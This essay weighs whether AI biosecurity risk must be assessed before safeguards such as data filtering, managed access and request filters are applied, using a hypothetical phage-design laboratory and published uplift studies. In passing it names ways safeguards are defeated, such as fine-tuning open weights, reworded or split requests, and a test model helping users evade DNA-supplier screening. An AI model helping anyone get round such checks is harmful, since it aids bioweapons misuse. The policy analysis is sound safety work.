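# Whether risk must be characterised before safeguards are applied to dual-use AI

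## What would it mean for risk characterisation to come before safeguards?

Dual-use AI means AI systems whose capabilities serve legitimate work and could also help someone cause serious harm. Most of the examples come from biology and cybersecurity. A system that finds flaws in software can help engineers patch them and intruders exploit them. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone could take a model that designs antibodies against an influenza protein and use it to help a virus bind better to human cells.

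"Risk characterisation" is the technical name for the conclusion of a risk assessment, which covers how likely and how severe the harm is, for whom, and with what uncertainty. A safeguard is any measure that makes a model harder to misuse, such as leaving dangerous data out of its training or checking who its users are. People who govern these systems disagree about which should come first. Some hold that nobody should restrict a model or its users until the risk is established. Others would tighten restrictions in stages as evidence arrives, or impose them during the assessment.

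Suppose a university laboratory has just trained a model on genome sequences to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, in the hope of treating infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The training data also included the genomes of many viruses that infect mammals. Nobody in the group has tested whether the model would help someone alter a human pathogen, and a proper test would take months. The paper is ready, and the group would normally post the model's files with it.

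The laboratory is invented, but real groups have been in nearly the same position. In August, the New York Times (2026) reported that researchers had designed working viruses with Evo, a family of genome models. Those viruses infect only bacteria, according to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, and the developers of Evo 2 had left the viruses of animals, plants and humans out of its training data. Scientists will need more experiments to learn whether the method works as well on other groups of viruses. Hanke speculated to the newspaper that someone might ask such a model for an influenza genome altered to make the virus more contagious or more deadly.

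### The model and the stages of its life

The laboratory has made a biological AI model, one that learned mainly from biological data such as protein or genome sequences. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, learn from text, images and code and can perform many tasks. The difference matters to an assessor because developers often build a biological model for one stated purpose, as Hanke and colleagues observe, and so can foresee its dangerous uses before they train it. EVEScape, for example, was built to predict which viral mutations will escape the immune system. A general-purpose model may turn out to be good at suggesting ideas for bioweapons even though its developers didn't intend that.

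The distinction isn't sharp. Some biological models are broad "foundation" models whose abilities are hard to predict. General-purpose AI agents can also now operate specialised biological tools, which makes those tools accessible to less skilled users, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*.

How the laboratory shares its model matters at least as much as what kind of model it is. A trained model consists largely of weights, the numbers it has learned. With open-weight release, anyone may download the weights, and the developer can't then recall the copies, monitor their use or make anyone install a correction. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's computers and users send in requests, so the developer can filter those requests, keep records and cut people off. Bengio and colleagues describe options ranging from models that a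 company keeps entirely to itself, through hosted access, to weights, data and code that anyone may use without restriction. One intermediate option is hosted fine-tuning, where users train the model further on their own data but never hold the weights.

Five stages of a model's life matter to the order of risk characterisation and safeguards. Developers gather the data, train the model, evaluate it and release it, and then other people use it. The hypothetical laboratory has trained its model but not yet evaluated it, so it can no longer choose the training data with misuse in mind.

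### Where the term comes from

The vocabulary of risk characterisation developed around chemicals that cause cancer. By the early 1980s critics had challenged US government decisions on saccharin, nitrites in food, formaldehyde insulation, asbestos and much else, and Congress ordered a study of how agencies judged such risks. The National Research Council published the study in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, often called the Red Book.

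The National Academies report separates risk assessment from risk management. Risk assessment is the scientific work of characterising the harm that exposure to a hazard might do to people's health. Risk management is the choice among regulatory responses, which involves politics, cost, engineering and value judgements about how much risk is acceptable. *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the chapter that defines the report's terms, divides assessment into four steps: hazard identification, dose-response assessment, exposure assessment and risk characterisation. Each step has a rough counterpart in AI.

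Hazard identification determines whether exposure to an agent can increase the incidence of a disease. For chemicals, assessors give most weight to studies of exposed people. Such studies are scarce, so assessors also rely on animal experiments, quick laboratory tests and a substance's structural resemblance to known carcinogens. For an AI model, the question is whether it can do anything that would help a person cause serious harm. Documented misuse would be the equivalent of studies of exposed people. Trials in which volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task correspond loosely to animal experiments, benchmark scores to quick laboratory tests, and the contents of the training data to molecular structure.

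Dose-response assessment relates the amount of exposure to the frequency of harm. For an AI model, a fair equivalent of dose-response is how far access to the model raises the chance of success for a person of given skill. Researchers try to measure this in uplift studies, where one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it with, for example, only the internet. The 1983 committee's difficulties at this step also apply to AI. The largest animal study then on record used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1%. Regulators often cared about risks between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so they had to extrapolate to lower doses, where curves that fitted the experimental data about equally well could diverge widely. Researchers who run uplift studies must similarly extrapolate from volunteers culturing harmless bacteria to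 a rare catastrophe.

Exposure assessment covers how much contact people have with a hazardous agent, how often and for how long, including the contact that would follow if a manufacturer released a new chemical. For AI, it has to count both the people who can reach the model and the people who would suffer if one of them misused it. The size of the first group depends almost entirely on how the laboratory releases the model, which it has not yet decided. Anyone with a suitable computer could reach the model if the laboratory posted the weights, but only forty people could if it hosted the model for forty known collaborators.

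Risk characterisation combines the dose-response and exposure estimates to calculate how often harm would occur under various conditions, and summarises the uncertainties. The committee remarked that this step requires judgement but no additional scientific knowledge. In its own risk characterisation, the laboratory might state how much a trained virologist and an amateur would each gain from the public weights, roughly how many people might try, and why confidence in each estimate is low.

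The 1983 scheme doesn't require a regulator to complete all four steps before acting. The committee wrote that an assessment might stop at hazard identification if an agency chose to regulate "without further analysis, for reasons of policy or statutory mandate". The committee was describing what agencies could do rather than recommending it, but someone who wants a full characterisation before any safeguard can't cite the scheme as the source of that rule. The Council didn't expect complete evidence either. Its chairman, Frank Press, wrote in the covering letter that incomplete data was the basic problem in risk assessment, and that reorganising the agencies would not solve it.

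The sequence is also circular, because an assessor can't estimate exposure without assuming how the developer will release the model and what safeguards will surround it. The 1983 committee had seen a version of this, since assessors already used exposure estimates to predict what control technologies would achieve. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) adapts a scheme from climate science that makes the dependence explicit by counting existing countermeasures, called "response", as one of four determinants of risk, alongside hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Hanke and colleagues would likewise raise a model's risk score the more openly its developers plan to share it, and lower the score if they plan safeguards. So a person who demands a characterisation before any safeguard is asking for the risk of the unguarded model. That request is coherent,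 but the laboratory will probably want figures for the guarded versions too.

### Four more terms

People, unlike chemicals, look for ways around safeguards. Because the harm depends on somebody's intentions, an AI assessor needs a threat model, which is a specific account of who could do what harm with a system, and by which steps. "Terrorists might use it" is too vague, but "A trained virologist uses the model to alter a known virus, orders the DNA from a commercial supplier and grows it" is specific enough to work with. From this, the assessor can work out what to test, and can see that a check by the DNA supplier might stop the plan even if the model's own safeguards fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends aiming safeguards at specific, plausible scenarios like this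 one. This is a modest case for doing some assessment first, since a developer has to know what a safeguard is for before choosing it, but a threat model falls well short of a characterised risk.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. If a model with the same abilities is already free to download, a laboratory's release adds little risk, however alarming those abilities are. But Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can compound over successive releases into a large total, even when each one looks acceptable on its own.

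Residual risk is what remains once safeguards are in place. Let R₀ be the yearly risk without the model, R₁ the risk with the model released without safeguards, and R₂ the risk with the model and its safeguards. The marginal risk of release without safeguards is R₁ − R₀. The residual risk is R₂, of which the model adds R₂ − R₀. Suppose the yearly risk of an attack of a given severity is 1 in 10,000 without the model, 4 in 10,000 with its weights public, and 2 in 10,000 with the model hosted under supervision. The safeguards then remove two thirds of the added risk.

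A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards. Developers use it as a proxy for risk because they can test what a model does but can't easily count the people who might misuse it. An if-then commitment is a promise to apply particular safeguards if a model reaches such a threshold, and several large AI companies have built their safety policies on such commitments. In a biological example from Hanke and colleagues, a developer might promise to restrict access to approved users if evaluations show the model can predict viable, high-fitness variants of viruses absent from its training data.

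### Safeguards by stage, and how easily each comes undone

People in the field use "safeguard" and its near-synonym "mitigation" very broadly. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 measures from 13 published frameworks, and counts any action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk as a mitigation. Of these measures, 248 concern governance and oversight, such as board structures and whistleblower protection, and others concern testing and auditing. But if testing a model is a mitigation, "assess before you mitigate" makes no sense. The dispute about order therefore requires a narrower meaning of "safeguard", namely a measure that makes misuse harder. An evaluation doesn't do that by itself, though a developer may make a safeguard depend on its result.

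Safeguards can be grouped by the stage at which they apply, but how easily each can be undone matters just as much when deciding whether to characterise risk first. A developer may want to remove a safeguard that proved unnecessary, and an attacker may want to bypass one that works.

| Stage | Typical safeguards | Can the developer lift it later? | Can a user defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Leaving out pathogen sequences or weapons-related text | Yes, by training further on the missing data | With open weights, often, by the same further training |
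| Training | Teaching the model to refuse; penalising harmful sequences; "unlearning" dangerous knowledge | Yes, with more training | With open weights, often with modest effort; on hosted models, sometimes through cleverly worded requests |
| Release | Withholding the model; staged release; managed access for approved users | Yes, at any time, by widening access | Through theft, leaks or a false identity |
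| Use | Filters on requests and answers; monitoring; closing accounts | Yes, almost at once | On hosted models, sometimes by splitting a task into innocent-looking pieces; with open weights, easily |
| Outside the model | DNA suppliers screening orders and customers | The decision rests with suppliers and governments | By finding a supplier that doesn't screen |

Data filtering is more robust than most other safeguards that developers can build into a model. The developers of Evo 1, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, an open protein model, left some viral data out of training. Hanke and colleagues report that the models did worse on misuse-related tasks but kept their overall function, although adding the missing data back can restore the lost ability. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing harmful material from training data can prevent hostile retraining ten times more effectively than defences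 added after training. Filtering also hinders legitimate science, since knowledge of biological sequences and pathogens helps people develop vaccines, as the Frontier Model Forum points out.

A laboratory can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot withdraw them once they are public. After release, the host's filters and account checks no longer protect against misuse, leaving only the safeguards built in during training and those applied by others, such as DNA suppliers. Hanke and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,100 biological models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse.

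### Three positions on the order

Assess-first is the position that a safeguard should wait until someone has characterised the risk it addresses. On this view, before the laboratory vets its users, someone must show who could do what with the model, how likely that is, and how much worse it would be than what people can already do. The fact that the model handles viruses is not enough to justify vetting.

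In a phased approach, each tier or stage of safeguards takes effect at a stated level of assessed risk. Hanke and colleagues propose a phased scheme that begins before training. Developers would submit a planned model for review if they could reasonably expect it to have a dangerous capability, or if they meant to train it on data above the lowest of five proposed "biosecurity data levels", which rank datasets by their potential for misuse. Reviewers would score risks and benefits and recommend proportionate measures. As a last resort, they could advise against building the model.

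The parallel approach is to apply provisional safeguards immediately, continue the assessment, and revise the safeguards based on its results. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, also opposes waiting and calls for layered defences before AI-enabled bioweapons capabilities become undeniable.

The positions differ in what protects the model before the test results arrive. Under assess-first, safeguards that depend on those results are not yet in place. A phased scheme applies whatever the current tier prescribes, and a parallel one applies provisional safeguards. A phased scheme can resemble either of the others, depending on its lowest tier. If that tier requires no safeguards, the scheme works like assess-first until a model crosses a threshold, whereas if it is strict, the laboratory would notice little difference from the parallel approach.

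### Four questions inside "must precede"

The claim that risk characterisation must come before safeguards combines four separate questions: which safeguard is meant, how much evidence it requires, who must supply that evidence, and what happens to the model in the meantime. People can agree on one of these questions and disagree on another.

The case for requiring a full risk characterisation first depends on the safeguard. It is stronger for stripping data from a training run that uses up a year's grant than for switching on a filter that an engineer could switch off the same afternoon. Data filtering also raises a timing problem, since nobody can test a model before it exists. Unless a forecast is enough, filtering can never follow a characterisation of the model it applies to. Hanke and colleagues think forecasts are feasible for models with a narrow, declared purpose, but concede that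 "reasonably anticipated" is a subjective standard that even experts apply differently.

How much evidence is needed before safeguards can be applied depends largely on what "characterised" means. It could mean a settled estimate, or a statement of what is known and what remains uncertain. The US Environmental Protection Agency acknowledged in its policy on risk characterisation that managers almost always have to decide on assessments less definitive than they would like. Safeguards might therefore never be applied if a settled estimate is required, whereas the laboratory could write a statement of what it doesn't know this week, with hardly any delay. It also matters whether safeguards require proof of danger or apply unless danger can be ruled out. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful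 help to novices. Had those companies required proof of danger, they would have released the same models without the added safeguards.

If risk must be characterised before safeguards are applied, someone has to produce the evidence. Developers know what went into the training data and how the model did on internal tests, and outsiders mostly don't. Governments may hold classified intelligence about who is seeking such weapons, which the laboratory will never see. The people best placed to report a risk may also have reasons not to. Hanke and colleagues worry that a lead researcher might not flag a model if a review could cost money or endanger future grants. Missing data favours release if the burden of proof is on critics to show that a model is dangerous, but counts against release if the developer must show that it is safe. The 1983 committee leaned towards caution on chemicals. It accepted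 evidence of hazard that was less direct because it did not want new substances to be released and then found years later to be powerful carcinogens.

While the assessors work, the laboratory can post the model's weights, restrict them to approved users, or release nothing. *Restricted Release of Advanced Biological Models Safeguards Biosecurity*, a position paper from a 2025 workshop, argues for restriction on the ground that only a small community of researchers legitimately needs such specialised systems. But restricting or withholding a model is itself a safeguard. If "assess first" means withholding the model until the results are in, the laboratory applies the strictest safeguard available before any characterisation. Publishing as usual until someone demonstrates a danger does put characterisation first, but the laboratory can then no longer restrict its own model if the assessment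 finds a serious risk.

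## Why insist on assessing the risk first?

The phage laboratory can't take its weights back once it has posted them, so waiting for a risk assessment before restricting anything may look reckless. People who favour assess-first reply that restrictions do damage too, and that nobody can tell whether the damage is worth it without knowing the risk. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

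1. A safeguard needs a defined target.
2. Restrictions impose costs on beneficial research.
3. Those costs are acceptable only in proportion to a marginal risk that someone has shown.
4. So someone must characterise the risk before anyone applies the safeguard.

No single author presents the argument exactly this way. Biologists and biosecurity specialists have made most of the arguments about targets and burdens on research, while the demand that marginal risk be demonstrated comes up most in disputes about AI law.

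### A safeguard needs a defined target

Rivera (2025) makes the fullest case for assessing risk first in biology, in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper written with Rebecca Mackelprang for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC). Biosecurity experts often recommend managed access for biological design tools, also called biological AI models. Under managed access, the developer decides who may use a model and on what conditions, usually by hosting it. Rivera objects that without well-defined threat models, it is unclear which tools merit managed access, who should run it and who should be allowed to use the tools. The paper concludes that managed access is probably not the right measure for current tools.

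The phage laboratory would run into this as soon as it tried to write an admissions rule. A rule that accepted anyone with a university post would keep out amateurs, most of whom couldn't grow a virus anyway, but admit a malicious virologist who worked at a university. If the laboratory is worried about the virologist, it would do better to look at what people ask the model to do. Rivera adds that academic developers aren't equipped to judge which applicants are trustworthy, and that leaving the decision to them could make access to scientific tools more unequal.

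A rule without a clear target can also cover the wrong models. In 2023 a US executive order, since rescinded, told developers to report any model trained mainly on biological data if the training took more than 10²³ computing operations. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins, took 1.38 × 10²³ and so exceeded the threshold. RFdiffusion, which designs proteins unknown in nature, took 2.14 × 10²⁰, less than a four-hundredth of the threshold, although Rivera thinks its abilities could well be more hazardous. Officials can count computing operations far more easily than they can estimate risk, but the count does not measure what a model can do.

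Even a company that can read its users' requests may struggle to tell who is dangerous. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in September. In one, a scientist worked for weeks on adapting H5N1 bird flu to spread more easily between people. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder that the pathogens in these cases already threaten public health in parts of the world, so studying them isn't suspicious on its own. He would want to know about the researcher's publications, institution and funding, among other things, before judging whether the work belonged to a weapons programme.

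However, the same cases count against waiting for a precisely defined risk before applying safeguards. Anthropic's filter caught the requests even though the company had not characterised the risk from any of these projects. This loosely targeted safeguard revealed specific people doing specific things, which is roughly the information a threat model needs.

Identifying a target also requires much less than characterising the risk, because a threat model doesn't have to establish how likely the harm is. Rivera's point therefore supports writing threat models first, which could take weeks, rather than waiting for a full characterisation. Some targets already exist. Rivera cites a 2025 report from the US National Academies that lists abilities worth watching for, such as inferring how a pathogen causes disease or reliably generating viral genomes that can replicate. Rivera considers the list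 only a start, but a laboratory whose model designs whole phage genomes could already use it to decide what to look for.

Testing does help developers find and fix gaps in safeguards they already have. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity group's tests of OpenAI's latest flagship model before its November release. The group tried an early version with the separate filters on biological requests switched off, and found that the model itself rarely refused to help users evade DNA suppliers' checks. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the assessment improved a defence that was already in place.

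### Restrictions impose costs on research

Few people dispute that restrictions have drawbacks. Researchers often need a biological model's weights to fine-tune it on their own data, or its code to build it into other software, and hosted access usually provides neither. According to Rivera, scientists protested in an open letter when *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code. They wrote that even the peer reviewers had been unable to examine the code, and that the hosted version allowed only ten submissions a day and a fixed list of small molecules. They also expected other groups to waste time rebuilding the system, as had happened with AlphaFold 2.

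Money is the most immediate obstacle for a university group. It would have to pay for servers, build software for handling users' requests, and maintain both after the grant ends, probably without extra staff. Checking users' identities would add to the work.

Restrictions may also fall on the people whose work society most wants. Vaccine researchers study the same viruses as an attacker would, and Lu and Lewis observe in *Governance strategies for biological AI* that many beneficial tasks are hard to tell from malicious ones. They complain that talk of "dual use" leads policymakers to focus on limiting risks rather than pursuing benefits, such as new antibiotics or treatments for very rare diseases. Restrictions affect routine work too. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) mentions an evaluation of virus-data retrieval that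 couldn't include newer Anthropic models because of biosafety restrictions.

This premise leaves out how much the drawbacks of safeguards vary. Data filtering left the general abilities of Evo and ESM3-open largely intact, but it made ESM3-open markedly worse at predicting the fitness of viruses, an ability some virologists would have wanted. (Shortly after Evo's release, other people got around its filter by fine-tuning the model on the missing kind of genomes.) A filter on a hosted model may inconvenience a handful of users, whereas withholding the weights affects everyone who wants to modify the model.

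It also matters who pays for restrictions. Rivera proposes that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories host risky models for academics, which would take the servers off the university's budget. Similarly, Lu and Lewis suggest testing models centrally because developers find it burdensome to do their own testing. There is also a precedent for access controls that researchers can tolerate. The US research programme All of Us, which links people's genomes to their medical histories, trains and screens each user once, then lets that person start new projects without applying again. Restrictions would still be a burden under these arrangements, but a good part of the burden that Rivera describes comes from asking small laboratories to impose them alone.

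### Costs in proportion to a shown risk

The premise about proportion carries most of the weight, and a little arithmetic makes it clearer. R₀, R₁ and R₂ again stand for the yearly risk without the model, with it unguarded and with it safeguarded. If H is the damage an attack would do and C the yearly cost of the safeguards, including lost research, then the safeguards are worth having when

(R₁ − R₂) × H > C.

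If an attack would do $100 billion of damage, then with the earlier invented figures of 1, 4 and 2 in 10,000, the safeguards prevent an average of $20 million of damage a year, so they are worth up to that much. Safeguards on the model can't remove the risk that existed without it, so R₁ − R₂ can never exceed the marginal risk, R₁ − R₀. Here that caps the value of any such safeguard at $30 million a year. If the marginal risk is zero, no safeguard on the model is worth any cost. This is why people who favour assess-first care so much about marginal risk.

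But the formula needs an estimate of the risk, whereas the premise requires the risk to have been *shown*. Suppose assessors think there is only a one-in-ten chance that the model adds any risk, and that if it does, the figures above apply. The expected benefit of the safeguards then falls to $2 million a year. A measure costing $100,000 would still pass if it achieved the same reduction, but a managed-access scheme costing $5 million would fail. Under a rule that counts only shown risks, both would fail, because the rule treats a one-in-ten chance as zero. People who accept the rest of the argument can still disagree about whether the risk must be shown.

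One serious argument for requiring a demonstrated risk is that, without one, whoever guesses the probability decides the outcome. A pandemic might do $10 trillion of damage, so a one-in-a-million yearly risk would justify spending $10 million a year, and nobody can tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk by reasoning alone. Past alarms also give some reason to distrust such guesses. Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, recalls that many people thought OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that companies have since run far more powerful models for years with minimal effect on security threats. That reasoning works better for models like the ones already in use than for a model that can do something new.

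### What researchers had shown by 2024, and since

If only demonstrated risks justify safeguards, the decision to apply them depends on the available evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the public evidence on two threat models: a chatbot helping someone gather information and plan a biological attack, and a biological AI model helping someone design a more harmful biological agent.

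They found four studies on chatbots. In the earliest, students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers concluded that such systems would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but did not check how the students would have done with the internet alone. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, made that comparison with 45 participants and OpenAI with 100. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from the chatbot. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but published too little detail for outsiders to judge the result.

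Peppin and colleagues thought biological models were still too brittle to be very dangerous. Drug designers, for instance, got worse results from AlphaFold's predicted structures than from structures determined by experiment. An attacker would also need laboratory skills, equipment and materials that no model supplies. The researchers concluded that current models posed no immediate risk, and recommended that mitigation start with better threat models and tests. They also warned that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the risk because of these findings. Their caution was warranted, since studies of 45 or 100 people can easily miss a moderate effect. The review found that nobody had demonstrated a risk, but this did not establish that the risk was small.

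Researchers have filled some of the gaps since then. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which Active Site had 153 novices spend up to eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that model the recovery of a virus from its genetic material. Of the 77 who could use chatbots, 4 completed the core steps (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the result is imprecise, and the data are consistent with any effect from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to more than a doubling. Chatbots did seem to help with growing cells. Among participants who stayed for the whole study, 80% of the chatbot group managed that task, compared with 63% of the internet group.

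Hands-on skill may not have been the main obstacle in the trial, although the results seemed to confirm that it was. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found another cause. One task required novices to pick the right DNA fragments from a set and join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the chatbot group as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. Mid-2025 chatbots gave bad advice that 2026 models no longer give, so Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find more uplift.

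Results on computer-based work already look different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Biological models have advanced too, and researchers have used Evo to design working phages. Peppin and colleagues found no immediate risk, but they were describing the models of 2024, so their finding can't settle what anyone should do about the models of late 2026. Still, no published trial has found that novices with chatbots complete the whole laboratory process at a significantly higher rate, so a person who insists on a demonstrated risk can still say that this one hasn't been demonstrated.

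Virologists might require even stronger proof. Walsh and Gronvall (2025), in *Virologist Opinions*, analysed 20 interviews from the summer of 2024, 19 of them with academic virologists. Most interviewees said they would need data from laboratory experiments to be convinced that an AI model could design a novel pathogen, and none suggested that computer results alone would be enough. Several doubted that AI could make pathogens worse when scientists can't routinely do so themselves. Walsh and Gronvall conclude that officials should agree on how to assess risks and benefits before pursuing specific interventions.

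The interviews are more useful for showing what working scientists would accept as proof than as a forecast. The researchers approached 84 people and interviewed 21, all at US institutions. Few of the interviewees used AI routinely or followed the policy debate closely, and many expected to change their minds. They also saw a problem with their own standard, because making a suspected new pathogen just to test a model would carry significant risk for little benefit. If only that experiment counts as showing the risk, and nobody should perform it, safeguards that depend on its result will never be applied.

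### How much evidence a policy needs

In AI law, the best-known demand for evidence came out of a dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced models that the governor vetoed in September 2024. That month, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence of risk, because major legislation could do more harm than good if its drafters didn't clearly understand the risks. They wanted researchers to study marginal risk by comparing AI with existing technologies such as internet search.

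Bommasani and colleagues don't define "highly committal", but the phrase limits which policies must wait for a risk assessment. It presumably covers a law banning the release of certain weights but not a duty to report test results. They also call for early-warning systems that combine laboratory testing with reports of real misuse, and for a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a model capability, to candidate responses. People who disagree about how likely a danger is could still agree on what to do if it appears. In 2024 Transformer, a publication on AI policy, took the idea further by proposing that governments and companies commit in advance to restrictions that begin only when a model shows a worrying capability, which would turn assess-first into a phased approach.

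The 2024 proposal has a gap, since a high standard of evidence is of little use if nobody has to produce any. Bommasani and a larger group of scholars addressed this in *Science* in July 2025. An interview from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, presents the article as a guide to how policymakers can expand the evidence base now. The article recommends that governments encourage testing before release, require major companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and track harm after release. It also recommends protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith, because such testing often breaks a company's terms of service.

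The scholars acknowledged that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had used demands for evidence to delay action. They proposed policies that would generate the missing evidence. A duty to test isn't a safeguard in the narrow sense, because it doesn't make misuse harder, so a government could impose one without abandoning the assess-first approach. But failing to look for risks would then disadvantage a developer rather than benefit it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises the high bar for evidence more fundamentally.

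### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that risk should be assessed first has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, nobody should apply any safeguard until the risk has been characterised. The weak version restricts this to burdensome or lasting safeguards, so developers could still use reversible measures that impose little burden before then.

Casado comes closest to the strong claim. He wants policymakers to depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI compared with other computer systems. He is a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI, and he acknowledged his bias at an event that Fortune (2024) covered. On the later a16z podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, he and two colleagues argued that until those risks are better understood, governments should regulate harmful uses of AI and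 leave its development alone. But Casado is writing about new laws, and his argument would still allow the phage laboratory to vet its own users, so even he doesn't defend the strong claim in full.

The others hold some form of the weak claim, and they differ over what has to wait.

| Who | What should wait for evidence | What can go ahead now |
|---|---|---|
| Casado | New regulation specific to AI | Existing rules for computer systems |
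| Bommasani and colleagues | Highly committal policy | Testing, transparency, incident reports, a blueprint of responses |
| Rivera | Managed access to most current biological models | Tiered access to risky data, DNA screening, public hosting for future high-risk models |
| Peppin and colleagues | Mitigation that rests on untested threat models | Better threat models and trials, especially for specialised biological models |
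| Walsh and Gronvall | Specific interventions | Agreed methods of assessment, monitoring of the technology |

Rivera allows many early measures. Besides those in the table, the white paper proposes that US agencies review federally funded projects whose researchers expect the model to have a capability of concern, both before awarding the money and before release. Rivera agrees with some protein designers that a design on a computer can't cause harm until somebody makes it, but argues that catching a threat at the design stage would work better than waiting for physical harm. Models may soon need far less laboratory work to find a working design, and Rivera expects tools that merit stricter control in the near to medium term.

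The weak claim holds up better against the objections. It doesn't require anyone to treat an uncertain risk as zero, and it requires more evidence when being wrong would do more harm. Open weights pose a problem for it, though. If a lasting restriction needs strong evidence because it is hard to undo, then a lasting release would seem to need it too, since a release is harder to undo than almost any restriction. Developers seldom apply that test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) observes that powerful biological tools often have open components by default rather than because someone deliberately assessed the risk.

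Under the weak claim, the phage laboratory could not justify a permanent vetting scheme on present evidence, and probably could not justify a hosting service that would use up its next grant. It could publish the paper now and withhold the weights for the few months that a proper test would take. The delay would slow other phage researchers' work, but the laboratory could end it at any time.

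## Why not wait for the assessment?

Even under the weak claim, the phage laboratory would hold back its weights for a few months before anyone had characterised the risk. People who oppose waiting think such cases are common, so they think assessing first is the wrong default. Few of them deny that early safeguards can go wrong.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, whereas evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report doesn't resolve the dilemma, since it makes no policy recommendations.

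The dilemma arises partly because developers can't always predict what a new model will be able to do, and tests before release don't reliably show how it will behave afterwards. Developers also keep much of what they do know to themselves. Market incentives make the problem worse, because a company doesn't bear the full cost of harm to third parties. The pace of change adds to it, since the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years.

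Rules adopted early can become outdated. Some, like the 2023 US reporting order, use thresholds based on training compute. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which these thresholds don't count.

Anthropic was one of the companies that added safeguards in 2025 without proof of danger, in its case for Claude Opus 4. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from the research institute Epoch AI, concluded that existing tests gave no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. It still found Anthropic largely justified, because the tests made the risk plausible and could not show much more than that. Anyone who requires the risk to be shown before safeguards are applied would have to disagree.

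Most arguments against waiting depend on a difference between acting too early and acting too late. One mistake may have far worse consequences than the other, or be much harder to correct.

### What waiting means at present

The dilemma assumes that somebody is gathering the evidence, but hardly anybody reports doing so for biological AI models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, published in 2026, covers 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. Only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment before release, and 2.3% had reported tests for dangerous abilities. Frontier language models, the most advanced general-purpose chatbots, account for well over half of both groups. Almost no specialised biological model, then, has an announced assessment to wait for.

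Safeguards are about as rare. Bengio and colleagues report that 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguard, while Hanke and colleagues give fewer than 1.5% of more than 1,100 models. Both figures come from Epoch AI, which counted different things each time, so the difference doesn't show that the share halved as the field grew. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) describes the earlier dataset.

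| | Villalobos and Atanasov | Epoch AI's later report |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 360 | 1,196 |
| How analysts chose them | Priority to recent models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact | Automated search of about 34,000 papers, with well-known models added by hand |
| Risk evaluations | Counted as a safeguard | Reported separately |
| Share with any safeguard | Fewer than 3% | 3.2% of all models: 95% of frontier language models and 1.4% of the rest |

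Hanke and colleagues use the 1.4% figure, which excludes frontier language models. Across the whole later dataset, the share is 3.2%, or about 38 models. Judging from the percentages, about 17 of these are specialised biological models. The two samples differ too much to show a trend in either direction.

Either number could mislead. Hanke and colleagues think most biological models pose no substantial risk, so most of the missing safeguards would have been unnecessary. The share of *dangerous* models with safeguards would be more useful, but neither survey gives it. The nearest substitute is a study cited by Bengio and colleagues, which found high misuse potential in 23% of the highest-performing biological tools. Of the tools with high misuse potential, 61.5% were fully open source. But the raters counted accessibility towards misuse potential, so the overlap between misuse potential and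 openness is partly a result of their method.

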